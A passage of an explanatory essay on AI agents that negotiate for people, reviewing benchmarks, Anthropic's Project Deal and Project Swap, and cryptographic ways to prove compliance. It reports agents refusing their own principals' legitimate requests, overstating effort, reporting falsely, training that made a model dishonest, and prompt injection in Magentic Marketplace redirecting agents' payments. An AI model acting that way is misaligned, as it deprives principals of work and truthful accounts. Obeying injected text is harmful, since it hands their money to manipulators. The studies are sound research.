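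But the candour check is crude. It would catch an agent that reported $52 when the buyer had offered $48. It would also flag the harmless question "May I propose $55?", so Liu treats a flag as a signal rather than a breach. It would miss the statement that the buyer had refused to go higher, which contains no figure to compare. PRESENT's judge can recognise such a statement, though it sometimes makes mistakes. Liu's program applies its rule consistently but covers much less. The two sets of figures don't measure the same thing, so Liu's lower rates don't show that these models are more truthful.

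All 17 models Liu tested are *open-weight*, which means anyone can download them, and Liu ran them with little or no reasoning before each answer. Liu didn't test the largest open models or any of the leading commercial ones.

### What one sentence can cost

Liu also measured how much surplus a principal loses when the agent reveals the principal's limit. Surplus in this test runs from 0, for a deal exactly at the limit, to 1, for the best deal a faithful agent could have reached. The careful rule-following program averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the program's messages and changed nothing else, the average fell to 0.00.

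The drop is to exactly zero because Liu designed the other side to respond to a disclosed limit by offering that amount and refusing to change the offer. Real counterparties may press less hard, and Liu notes that today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they know.

The loss was smaller for language models because they had less surplus to lose. When Liu inserted the same kind of sentence into the messages of two small models, their average surplus fell by 0.21 and 0.12. The drop was this small partly because the models had often revealed the limit anyway. In the cases where they hadn't, and where they reached a deal both with and without the inserted sentence, surplus fell by about 0.3.

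If the seller's agent had written "We can't go below $40" to such a buyer, the bicycle would have sold for $40. The agent could then truthfully report that it had kept to the seller's minimum and that the buyer wouldn't pay more. To be candid, it would also have to tell the seller that it had revealed the minimum and that this had set the price.

### Agents that don't try and agents that won't answer

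An agent's claim that it did its best is harder to check than a figure. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) offers a way to check it by scoring effort and results separately. *Outcome optimality* is the principal's share of the available surplus, which would be 0.3 for the seller of the bicycle. *Due diligence* is how often the agent acted as a simple program modelling a reasonable negotiator would have in the same position. That program gathers information first, opens with a favourable offer and concedes only when better options have run out.

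The researchers tested four models as buyers in a marketplace and as assistants arranging meetings. Almost every negotiation ended in a deal, but the marketplace buyers captured almost none of the surplus. GPT-4.1 scored low on both diligence and price in 95% of its marketplace tasks. The other three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were diligent but got poor prices in roughly 90% of theirs.

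A user would get a similarly bad price from GPT-4.1 and the other models, but the claim "I pushed hard and they wouldn't move" would usually be false from GPT-4.1 and might be true from the others. Microsoft Research didn't test what the agents told their users afterwards. Its measure of diligence could still help an auditor because, unlike outcome optimality, it doesn't require knowing the other side's limit. The auditor would have to accept the researchers' idea of a reasonable negotiator, which doesn't allow for a seller who prefers being friendly to getting another $3.

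Agents can also fail their principals by refusing to give them information. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, count this as a failure in PrincipalBench, a set of 75 tasks in which an agent deals with another party for its principal. The benchmark also covers subtle leaks to the other party. An agent that says the seller "seems pretty motivated" weakens the seller's position without giving a number, and one that writes "willing to take $12k" in an advertisement reveals the seller's limit before negotiation begins.

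Li and Shi compared 13 models on 36 of the tasks. Nine failed in less than 20% of cases, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%. These three rarely leaked anything, but they often refused legitimate requests, such as a principal's request for a summary of their own notes.

Instructions to keep secrets can make this worse. The researchers wrote a prompt telling the agent to treat the other party as an "adversarial stranger". In a follow-up test of 12 tasks, agents with this prompt refused their own principal in 9, apparently because they mistook the principal for the stranger. When the researchers labelled each message to show who would read the answer, they refused in 3. An agent that has learned to hide the seller's minimum price from buyers could likewise refuse to tell the seller what happened.

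PrincipalBench doesn't check whether an agent's report of a negotiation is true. Its scores come mostly from language models acting as judges, and another language model plays the other party. The two main judges agreed completely on clear cases from the larger models, but only weakly on borderline answers from a small model.

### Does tougher bargaining make an agent less honest?

A negotiator needs to keep secrets from the other side and resist its pressure, while being open with its own principal. It isn't obvious that one model can learn both. Li and Shi cite Claude Opus 4.7, whose training included business skills and resistance to hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It left that training out for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals. This is one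 company's experience with one change, but it suggests that training an agent to bargain well can make it less truthful.

PRESENT found a related pattern in what agents told the other side. They described a flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17.4% of runs with a user present, compared with 2.9% without one. One user called their goal "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". The researchers don't count this as misconduct, because it can be a legitimate tactic. It barely affected the payout.

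People who negotiate for others behave similarly. In *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations*, Gelfand and Realo (1999) review more than two decades of research and report that representatives who must answer to the people they represent, called *constituents*, concede less, use more aggressive tactics and find it harder to reach agreement. Their evidence for negotiations in which one side's gain is the other's loss includes a 1974 experiment by Klimoski and Ash. In a 1972 study by Alan Benton, accountable representatives also took longer, rejected more offers and reached more unequal deals.

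Later work largely agrees. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, again found that people negotiating alone became competitive when they had to answer to constituents, but members of a negotiating team each felt little responsibility for the result. Aaldering and Kopelman, in *Dovish and Hawkish Influence in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations*, found in an online experiment that representatives were less competitive when they did not have to answer to anyone.

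Representatives bargain hard partly because they guess what their constituents want. In a 1973 experiment that Gelfand and Realo describe, representatives without instructions bargained much like those who had been told to compete. The agent that turned a flexible target into a "non-negotiable" one did something similar, though it had been explicitly told not to invent a stricter limit.

Having to answer to constituents doesn't necessarily make negotiators tougher. In Gelfand and Realo's experiments, with Caucasian and Asian American students and with students in the United States and Estonia, the effect depended on how strongly people valued their group over themselves. They conclude that representatives do whatever their culture treats as normal. The review also cites Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's 1984 work as suggesting that a personal relationship with the other negotiator can offset pressure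 from constituents. Applying these findings to AI is only an analogy, but if models react in a comparable way, developers might be able to change what an agent assumes its principal wants.

The agents in PRESENT most closely resembled people in their toughness. Both bargained harder when somebody was waiting for the result. Bargaining harder often led to worse outcomes for people when a good deal depended on finding trades across several issues. In PRESENT's two games of that kind, agents with a user gained nothing, although they earned more when bargaining over money.

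PRESENT cites experiments in which people who represented a group were somewhat more willing to make false promises and misrepresent facts than people who negotiated for themselves. Representatives sent fewer deceptive messages when their group had urged them to be honest than when it had tolerated deception. But these experiments measured deception of the other side, not of the people being represented, so they don't show whether PRESENT's rate of false reports is high or low by human standards.

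The seller could tell an agent, too, that honesty matters, but Liu's experiment doesn't show whether a direct instruction to report truthfully would work. Liu gave one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a checklist of its five duties to go through before every action, and its faithful success stayed at 30%. That score leaves out candour, and the checklist item on candour covered only whether the agent's factual claims had support.

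## Can principals tell how well they were represented?

Even if the seller's agent reports every message accurately, the seller doesn't learn whether another agent would have got more than $52 for the bicycle. A sale happens only once, so there is usually nothing to compare it with. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment that made comparison possible by running the same market four times.

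In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting their principals again. The goods were real and included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

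In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to hand over the goods. Participants didn't know which market was real or how the four differed until they had completed a survey.

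### One bicycle, two prices

One employee sold a folding bicycle, about ten years old and in need of repair, to the same colleague in two of the markets. It sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. In the $65 sale, the seller's agent suggested about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference. From an accurate report of the $38 sale alone, the seller could not have known that the other agent got $27 more.

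This comparison keeps the bicycle, the two people and their instructions the same. It doesn't quite isolate the effect of the seller's model, because a language model can bargain differently each time and the rest of the market differed too. Averages over many items are better evidence, since Anthropic assigned the models at random in the two mixed markets. The table compares the results of people with Opus and people with Haiku. A difference is *statistically significant* if chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

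| Measure | Average difference with Opus | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | No |

The price differences are large for this market, where the median item cost $12. Anthropic warns that the differences may overstate the model's effect if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals. Opus agents may have gained partly by asking for higher prices at the start. An Opus agent selling a lab-grown ruby asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65, while a Haiku agent selling the same ruby asked for $40 and came down to $35.

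### The losers didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Ratings at both ends could also cancel out to an average near 4, but satisfaction scores, which don't have this problem, barely differed either.

In the survey, people also ranked the four markets by everything their agents had bought and sold for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. But with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant by the usual standard, so the survey could easily have missed a modest preference.

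Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, attributes the blindness to people seeing the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That is true of anyone who uses an agent in ordinary life, but it isn't the whole explanation here. The survey showed participants their results from all four markets, so the 11 who preferred the weaker agent's results had seen both agents' results.

They weren't necessarily mistaken. The agents bought different things in different markets, and someone might gladly overpay by a few dollars for a book they had long wanted to read. In that case, their satisfaction reflects what they got more than how well the agent bargained.

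Some failures are obvious, as when one participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Paying $2.45 too much for a used item is much harder to notice, because few people know what it should cost. If an app store ranked negotiating agents by users' ratings, Opus and Haiku might well rank about equally.

These figures may not generalise far. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading spare belongings with colleagues, and one asked Claude to be "nice and not a haggler" because the others were coworkers. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Claude models represented both sides, and Anthropic, which sells those models, has an interest in showing that the stronger one is worth having. Anthropic also says it didn't make the market especially competitive. A business that set out to exploit weak agents might widen the price gap, and buyers who compared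 prices carefully might notice it more often.

### Would firmer instructions have helped?

A seller unhappy with $52 in Project Deal would probably have done little better by telling the agent to be tougher. Some participants asked for hard bargaining, and one told Claude to "lowball at first". Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the instruction had no significant effect on the sale price. It also didn't significantly change the chance of a sale or what buyers who asked for it paid.

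The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent played the part throughout the negotiation for the folding bicycle, tipping its dusty hat and wiping away tears.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence about models because people chose their own instructions. Those who asked for toughness may have differed in other ways, such as having more desirable things to sell. The result seems to conflict with the large negotiation competition run from MIT, in which agents with more dominant instructions got more from the deals they closed. But those entrants were writing instructions for a smaller model and trying to win a competition, while most of the Anthropic employees were answering questions in a short interview, and a carefully written strategy may have more effect than an instruction to "bargain hard".

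A later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), compared the two influences more directly. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, and their Claude agents bartered on an open trading floor to find them a book they would enjoy. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. Because the researchers chose the instructions in these re-runs, the personalities of people who had asked for toughness couldn't distort the comparison.

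Project Swap also measured how well the agents understood their principals. Each participant ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the one the agent produced after a five-minute chat with the participant. The two rankings agreed on which book was better in 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short of what it could have achieved mainly because they lacked information about their principals.

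A principal who got a dull book could easily blame the haggling, even though the agent had bargained skilfully for a book it wrongly believed they would like. The mistake wouldn't appear in the negotiation transcript because it happened earlier, in the chat.

### Causes that the terms don't reveal

The size of a buyer's budget can affect the price even when the budget is not a constraint. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over real products, from electronic devices to property. The researchers gave both agents the retail price, but gave the wholesale cost only to the seller's agent and the budget only to the buyer's agent. They varied the budget from below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

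Buyers' agents with larger budgets obtained smaller discounts, with a difference of almost nine percentage points between the average discounts at the largest and smallest budgets. This is partly because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't buy without a discount. But the researchers also saw agents with generous budgets accept the seller's price as soon as it was affordable, although they were instructed to get the lowest price possible. Some even paid more than the retail price, typically after the seller's agent asked about the budget early on, the buyer's agent revealed it, and the seller's agent raised its price to match.

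The buyer of the $52 bicycle might therefore have paid less if they had told their agent "up to $60" instead of "up to $80", but they couldn't tell this from the price. Overspending is much easier to catch, because a user could compare the price with the budget. In the study, buyers' agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in almost 12% of cases.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated what a weak agent costs its principal. They used 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they compared, with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline. Sellers received 9.5% less on average when one of three weaker models replaced their agent, and buyers paid roughly 2% more when one replaced theirs. The average price was over $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates these percentages, and they may not hold for cheaper goods. All the models are also old by the standards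 of late 2026.

With more than two parties, the order in which offers arrive can matter more than their quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors and dealt with the businesses' agents. Every model tested favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever choosing the third. This supports the tent prototype's rule of waiting for every supplier's answer.

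When Bansal and colleagues showed customers' agents 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit, after subtracting what they paid, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The researchers suspect that the longer list led some agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses, whose offers arrived early and were accepted. Yet a customer who heard "I searched 100 restaurants for you" would probably think the agent had been thorough.

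Businesses in the simulation could also try to manipulate the agents through their descriptions. Some claimed invented awards or thousands of happy customers, and some warned of food poisoning at other restaurants. Others used prompt injection to order the agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were more susceptible, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business. The businesses and customers were synthetic and newer models may resist better, but prompt injection also worked on negotiating agents in the MIT competition.

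A manipulated agent may give a sincere but wrong explanation. It could tell its user that it chose a restaurant for its award, not knowing the award was fake. In a negotiation, a seller's agent that revealed the seller's minimum price after reading a planted instruction might blame the low sale price on weak demand. A seller who is satisfied with the price has no reason to search the transcript for the planted text.

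### Re-running the negotiation

The researchers found most of these effects by changing one thing and rerunning the negotiation. A principal could do the same. The bicycle seller would replace their agent with another model, keep the instructions and the buyer's agent the same, and repeat the sale many times. The seller would also have to repeat the sale with the original agent, because the $52 might have been a lucky or unlucky result.

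If the original agent averaged $53 in these re-runs and the replacement averaged $60, the choice of agent probably cost the seller about $7. If both averaged $53, the seller could stop blaming the agent. The buyer's agent still bargains for the buyer in a re-run, unlike in the responsibility calculations borrowed from driving.

Re-runs can also show which side's agent matters more. Zhu and colleagues paired every model with every other. The average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points when they changed the buyer's agent and kept GPT-3.5 as the seller's, but by up to 14.9 points when they changed the seller's agent and kept GPT-3.5 as the buyer's. In a market like that, a seller has much more reason than a buyer to ask whether a different agent would have done better.

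The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference the principal wants to detect. Suppose the bicycle's price varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $8, so most results fall within $8 of the average. The seller would then need about 110 runs with each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $3, and a difference that small isn't worth paying for 220 negotiations to detect. For a difference as large as the $27 in Project Deal, a handful of runs would usually be enough. A company that buys tents every month could justify many more runs, and a developer could run one test on behalf of all its agent's users.

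Most real sales can't be re-run exactly. Anthropic could repeat its markets because it controlled the agents on both sides. The seller of the bicycle doesn't have the buyer's agent, and the buyer has good reason not to lend it, since enough repetitions would reveal roughly the most the buyer would have paid. A human buyer would remember the first negotiation. The company behind either agent may have replaced the model since the sale, and other people interested in the bicycle that week may have bought one elsewhere.

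The seller can still test the agent on simulated buyers with a range of limits and bargaining styles. The seller has to make up those limits, but if another model gets better prices from nearly all the simulated buyers, it would probably have done better against the real one too. The agent's report could then say, "In 200 practice sales, I got an average of 35% of the available surplus, and another model you could have used got 48%." Someone other than the agent or its developer should run the practice sales, since both would benefit from choosing buyers who are easy to beat.

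Stand-ins can test how well an agent bargains, but not whether it has its principal's preferences right. To check this, the seller could use the ranking exercise from Project Swap. Before the sale, the seller would rank ten possible deals, such as $52 on Thursday or $58 next week, and compare the list with the agent's ranking. This takes a few minutes and needs nothing from the buyer. The seller who typed "$40 minimum" and forgot to mention Friday would probably notice the omission in time to correct it.

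## How much can be shown without giving away either side's secrets?

A complete explanation of the $52 includes both limits, so it would reveal the buyer's $80 to the seller and the seller's $40 to the buyer.

This does harm when the two deal again. Suppose the seller repairs and sells bicycles, and a month later the buyer wants a similar one, with both sides' limits unchanged. A buyer's agent that knows the seller's $40 limit can offer $41 and refuse to go higher. The seller would still rather sell than not, so the buyer could pay $11 less than last time. A seller's agent that knew the buyer's $80 limit could likewise hold out for $79. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), a paper in economic theory, builds on the same premise, that someone who sets the terms and knows the other side's situation will leave that side just enough to make taking part worthwhile.

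If both limits were revealed, neither side would have this advantage and they might settle near $60. But the buyer, who paid $52, has no reason to want that. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) prove that agents that can make their disclosures conditional can, under certain conditions, reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. Conditional disclosure could prevent missed deals, but it would not protect either principal in later negotiations, because each would still know what it had learned about the other.

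### Limits leak through the offers

An agent can reveal its principal's limit through its offers without ever stating it. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of Alice, whose agent may pay up to $3,000 for health insurance. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The increases shrink from $250 to $100. If each later increase were again 40% of the one before, the offers would level off at about $3,017, so an insurer could guess Alice's limit quite closely. Liu, who measured the harm from stating a limit outright, cites Rani's paper for this indirect kind of leak.

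In Rani's model, an agent with limit *L* opens at *o* and plans to reach its limit after *T* rounds. In round *t* it offers

*o* + (*L* − *o*) × (*t*/*T*)^*a*,

where *a* controls how quickly it concedes. Suppose the buyer's agent opened at $45, planned five more rounds and conceded at a steady pace, so that *a* is 1. Its next offer would be 45 + 35 × 1/5 = $52. A seller's agent that knows the plan can run this backwards. The buyer's agent moved $7 in a fifth of its rounds, so it will move $35 in all, and its limit must be $80. With a limit of $52, the same plan would have produced an offer of $46.40.

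A seller with one transcript doesn't know the agent's plan, so the offers of $45 and $52 could have come from either buyer. A shop that has bargained with thousands of copies of the same agent might well know it. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three kinds of prediction program on them. The programs predicted the limit to within $300 (5% of the range) in 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would have come that close in about 10%.

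Rani's defence adds a random amount to each offer, large at first and smaller later. The programs' accuracy fell to between 33% and 40%, but the share of negotiations that succeeded also fell, from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long.

The evidence for this defence is limited. The simulated agents all followed the formula, which made their limits easier to infer, and the observers never made offers designed to test the limit. Rani's privacy theorem assumes that the agent caps its offers at a public figure above its limit, but in the experiments the agent capped them at the limit itself, which can give the limit away. Rani also reports that the noise slightly improved the results, but the measure divides the agreed price by the limit, so a buyer who pays more gets a higher score.

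Random offers also complicate the agent's report to its own principal. If the buyer asks why the agent offered $52, part of the true answer may be that it drew a random number.

### Sealing a value

The German poet Goethe once wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a work. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and invited the publisher to bid. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski retell the story in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) to show why people might want to do without a trusted go-between.

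The method starts with a *commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Before the first offer, the seller sends the buyer a string of numbers that fixes the $40 minimum without revealing it. The seller can open the commitment later but can't change what is inside.

Canetti and colleagues seal each binary digit of the price separately, using two public numbers, *g* and *h*. For each digit, the seller picks a secret random number *k*, computes *g*^*k* if the digit is 0 or *h*^*k* if it is 1, and sends the remainder after dividing the result by a huge prime. The buyer can't tell whether the seller used *g* or *h*. The seller can't later pass off a 0 as a 1, because that would require solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could solve it, so protecting against one would require a different method.

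Opening the commitment later proves that the minimum was $40 from the start. A seller could also seal private rules this way, such as "ask for more at least once before accepting", so that an auditor could check that nobody wrote them afterwards to fit what the agent did. But the seller has to do the sealing, because an agent that seals its own mandate could seal a minimum of $0 and then accept any price without breaking it.

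### Proving that $52 was not below the minimum

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the seller's agent wants to prove that $52 was no lower than the sealed minimum without opening it. Written in binary, the two figures are:

| | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, $52 (public) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
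| Minimum, $40 (sealed) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Canetti and colleagues' test checks every column where the price has a 0. In each one, the minimum must also have a 0, or it must have a 0 in some column further left where the price has a 1. If all these columns pass, the minimum can't exceed the price.

1. In the 64 column, the minimum has a 0.
2. In the 8 column, the minimum has a 1. But in the 16 column, further left, the price has a 1 and the minimum has a 0, so the minimum has already fallen behind.
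3. In the 2 and 1 columns, the minimum has a 0.
4. For each of these four columns, the agent proves that at least one of the digits that would satisfy the test is a 0, without showing which one.

If the agent had sold for $38, which is 0100110 in binary, it would have failed at the 8 column, where the minimum has a 1 and the price has a 0. The only column further left where the price has a 1 is the 32 column, and the minimum has a 1 there too.

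To prove that a sealed digit *C* is a 0, the agent must show that it knows the secret *k* for which *C* = *g*^*k*. It picks another random number *w* and sends *g*^*w*. The buyer replies with a random challenge *e*, and the agent answers with *z* = *w* + *ek*. The buyer checks that *g*^*z* equals *g*^*w* × *C*^*e*. For example, if *g* is 2, *k* is 7 and we use remainders after division by 23, then *C* is 13. If *w* is 3 and *e* is 4, then *z* is 31, and both sides of the check equal 6. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. An agent that didn't know *k* could pass only by guessing the challenge beforehand, and the random *w* keeps the buyer from working out *k*.

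When any one of several digits is acceptable, the agent can fake the exchanges for the others by choosing their challenges in advance. The buyer sets the total the challenges must add up to, so the agent can't choose them all and has to answer at least one honestly.

This proof is of little use to the seller, who already knows the minimum. It could reassure the buyer that the agent was allowed to sell at this price, or let a marketplace check thousands of agents without collecting their principals' limits.

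The seller would learn more from a proof by the buyer's agent. If the buyer had sealed a limit before the negotiation, the same method could prove that it was below $60, and "they wouldn't go higher" would no longer be a guess. A buyer with a sealed limit of $80 couldn't give this proof, so if other buyers gave it routinely, a refusal would suggest a limit of $60 or more.

Such proofs take little computing time. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a $10 million cap without revealing that it is for $7.35 million. A proof of this type took 6.2 milliseconds to make and one millisecond to check. Each proof works for only one request, so an agent can't reuse it for a different order.

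Proving how a model reached a decision is difficult. According to Gopalakrishna, it takes about 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters computed a single output correctly. Criteria that require judgement, such as whether a message suits a client, can't be checked with this kind of proof.

### Calculating the price in secret

The two principals could also use *secure computation* to apply a rule such as "split the surplus equally" to their limits without showing the limits to anyone. One version splits each secret into random-looking shares, and a paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) applies it to negotiation.

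Suppose two independent servers do the arithmetic and keep only the last three digits of every sum. The seller splits 40 into 713 and 327, which add up to 1,040, and sends one share to each server. The buyer does the same with 80, splitting it into 258 and 822. The first server adds its two shares and gets 971, and the second gets 149. These totals add up to 1,120, which becomes 120, and half of that is $60. Neither server learns anything about either limit, provided that they don't share the numbers they received with each other.

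The seller has learned the buyer's limit, because anyone who knows the rule, the $60 price and the seller's $40 limit can work out that the buyer's limit was 2 × 60 − 40 = $80. It is just as easy to work out under the rule that discourages lying, which sets the bicycle's price at $56.67. Secure computation keeps the inputs secret during the calculation, but people can still draw conclusions from the result.

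To reveal less, the principals need a rule whose result depends less on their limits. They could fix a price of $53 in advance, perhaps the going rate, and compute only whether both would accept it. If both would, the seller learns only that the buyer's limit was at least $53. But a seller with a minimum of $54 could not sell to a buyer whose limit was $80.

Secrecy is most valuable when there is no deal. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a bargaining procedure for a company and the criminals who have locked its data. The two sides run the calculation in encrypted form without an intermediary, which suits parties who are unlikely to agree on one. If they reach no agreement, the attacker learns nothing about how much the company values its data.

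*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) uses a secret calculation to check, before bargaining begins, whether the two sides' price ranges overlap. The check returns only yes or no, and it saves the agents from pointless negotiations. It could still leak a lot if an agent could repeat it with invented limits, because seven answers are enough to find one whole-dollar minimum among 128.

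Agents could instead bargain inside sealed hardware, a part of a computer that even its owner can't look into. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for inventors, who have to describe an idea to sell it but can't take the description back if the buyer doesn't pay. The agents can discuss the invention freely inside, and the hardware releases the details and the payment together only if they agree (*Security awareness in LLM agents*, 2026). Bicycle agents could compare limits there and release only the price and an agreed account of it. Both principals would have to trust the hardware, and *NDAI Agreements* accepts that some secrets are too valuable for it to protect fully.

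### Proving that a hidden rule is honest

A seller may want to hide its entire pricing rule because the rule would reveal costs or strategy. Canetti and colleagues show that the seller can commit to the rule, prove that it has a stated property, and later prove that the outcome followed from it.

One of their examples has two secret prices. A buyer whose stated value is at least twice the first price gets a 50% chance of getting the item and pays that price. If the value is also at least twice the second price, the buyer gets the item for certain and pays both prices. The buyer does best by being honest exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. If the prices are $30 and $20, for example, a buyer who values the item at $55 and says so gets nothing, but by claiming $60 would get it for $50. The seller can prove that the first price is no higher than the second without revealing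 either, so the buyer knows that lying won't help.

The proof says nothing about whether the prices are reasonable. A rule can reward honesty and still charge far more than the going rate.

### When the same fair rule produces no sale

Two agents may fail to agree even if both prove that they followed the same fair rule, because they apply it to different estimates. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) analyses a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that each estimate what an item is worth to the buyer. Their principals have told both agents to leave the buyer a fixed share of that worth.

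In another example, a different bicycle is worth $90 to the buyer if it is sound and $30 if it needs repair, and the two are equally likely. The seller's agent has evidence that it is sound, and this kind of evidence is right 78% of the time. The buyer's agent has evidence that it needs repair, and that kind is right 72% of the time. Both agents must leave the buyer 20% of the bicycle's worth. These percentages come from one of Xie's own examples.

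| Evidence used | Estimated worth | Price under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent's only | $76.80 | $61.44 |
| The buyer's agent's only | $46.80 | $37.44 |
| Both | $64.78 | $51.82 |

Both agents follow the same instruction. The seller's agent asks for $61.44 and the buyer's agent will pay at most $37.44, so there is no sale.

*Signal attestation*, one of two kinds of proof that Xie distinguishes, proves what evidence the seller's agent had. It would raise the most that the buyer's agent will pay from $37.44 to $51.82. The two agents would still not trade unless the seller's agent also took account of the buyer's evidence and lowered its price to match.

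*Execution attestation* proves that the agent applied the promised rule and didn't, for example, charge more because the buyer seemed desperate. A proof helps only if it addresses what the two sides disagree about. This one would help if the buyer's agent was refusing because it suspected overcharging, but it wouldn't save this sale because it gives the buyer no reason to think the bicycle is worth more.

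Execution attestation may also change the mandates. In another of Xie's numerical examples, a seller who can't prove restraint prices freely, and the buyer responds with a strict limit. With attestation, the seller follows a restrained pricing rule, the buyer relaxes the limit, and the seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen and has no data on how often it would. The model implies that sellers may supply too much proof, because evidence that merely justifies a higher price can leave buyers worse off.

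### Three objections

An agent that sold for $41 could give the same proof of compliance, so the proof doesn't explain the outcome. It should support a statement that the seller can understand. Canetti and colleagues compare it with the lock icon in a web browser, which people rely on without following the mathematics because independent experts have checked the software. But reassurance can be misplaced. Roy and Singh report 27% higher trust scores when users could see a trail of the agent's decisions, which doesn't show that users understood the decisions or that the decisions were good.

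A sealed value may also be false, just like a limit reported to the neutral calculator. A buyer with $80 to spend could seal $55 and prove that it was below $60. Gopalakrishna tries to address this problem for business records by having sealed hardware certify which program read the value. So far he has tested the design only with a software stand-in for the hardware's certificate, and the design doesn't by itself show that the program received the right data. Checking a buyer's limit would be harder still because, unlike a client's order in a database, it is recorded only where the buyer chose to write it.

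The principals can make a false limit risky, though. If a marketplace refuses any price above the sealed limit, a buyer who seals $55 loses the bicycle whenever the seller holds out for $58. Some buyers would still take that risk, just as some bidders in a sealed auction bid below their true value.

Finally, an agent can choose to prove only the facts that make it look good. The seller's agent might compare $52 with ten price guides and produce a valid proof that it beats one of them. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies someone who publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more and reveal only some of the results. If the audience is unsure enough how many extra tests were possible, and the extra tests could have helped, this person cannot persuade as well as someone who could run only the announced test. The seller would do better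 to fix the list of disclosures before the negotiation, make every item compulsory and give little weight to anything else the agent volunteers.

### Simpler arrangements

The principals could seal their limits and open them after a year, when a one-off buyer and seller no longer have anything to lose by revealing them. The seller would eventually get a full explanation, and neither side could change its limit in the meantime. This suits a household selling one bicycle much better than a company that buys tents from the same suppliers every season. Canetti and colleagues note that revealing some trade secrets can do harm even years later.

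Or each side could keep its full records sealed and open them only to an arbiter, and only if somebody complains. The arbiter could leak secrets, as Goethe's lawyer did. The principals could reduce that risk by splitting the key to the records between two arbiters, as in the secret calculation, so that neither could read them alone.

Some checks don't require reading the messages. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) presents a system for verifying facts about agents' communications, such as how many messages of each type they sent, without exposing the content. If counter-offers were a separate type, an auditor could confirm that the seller's agent had asked for more at least once without seeing any prices.

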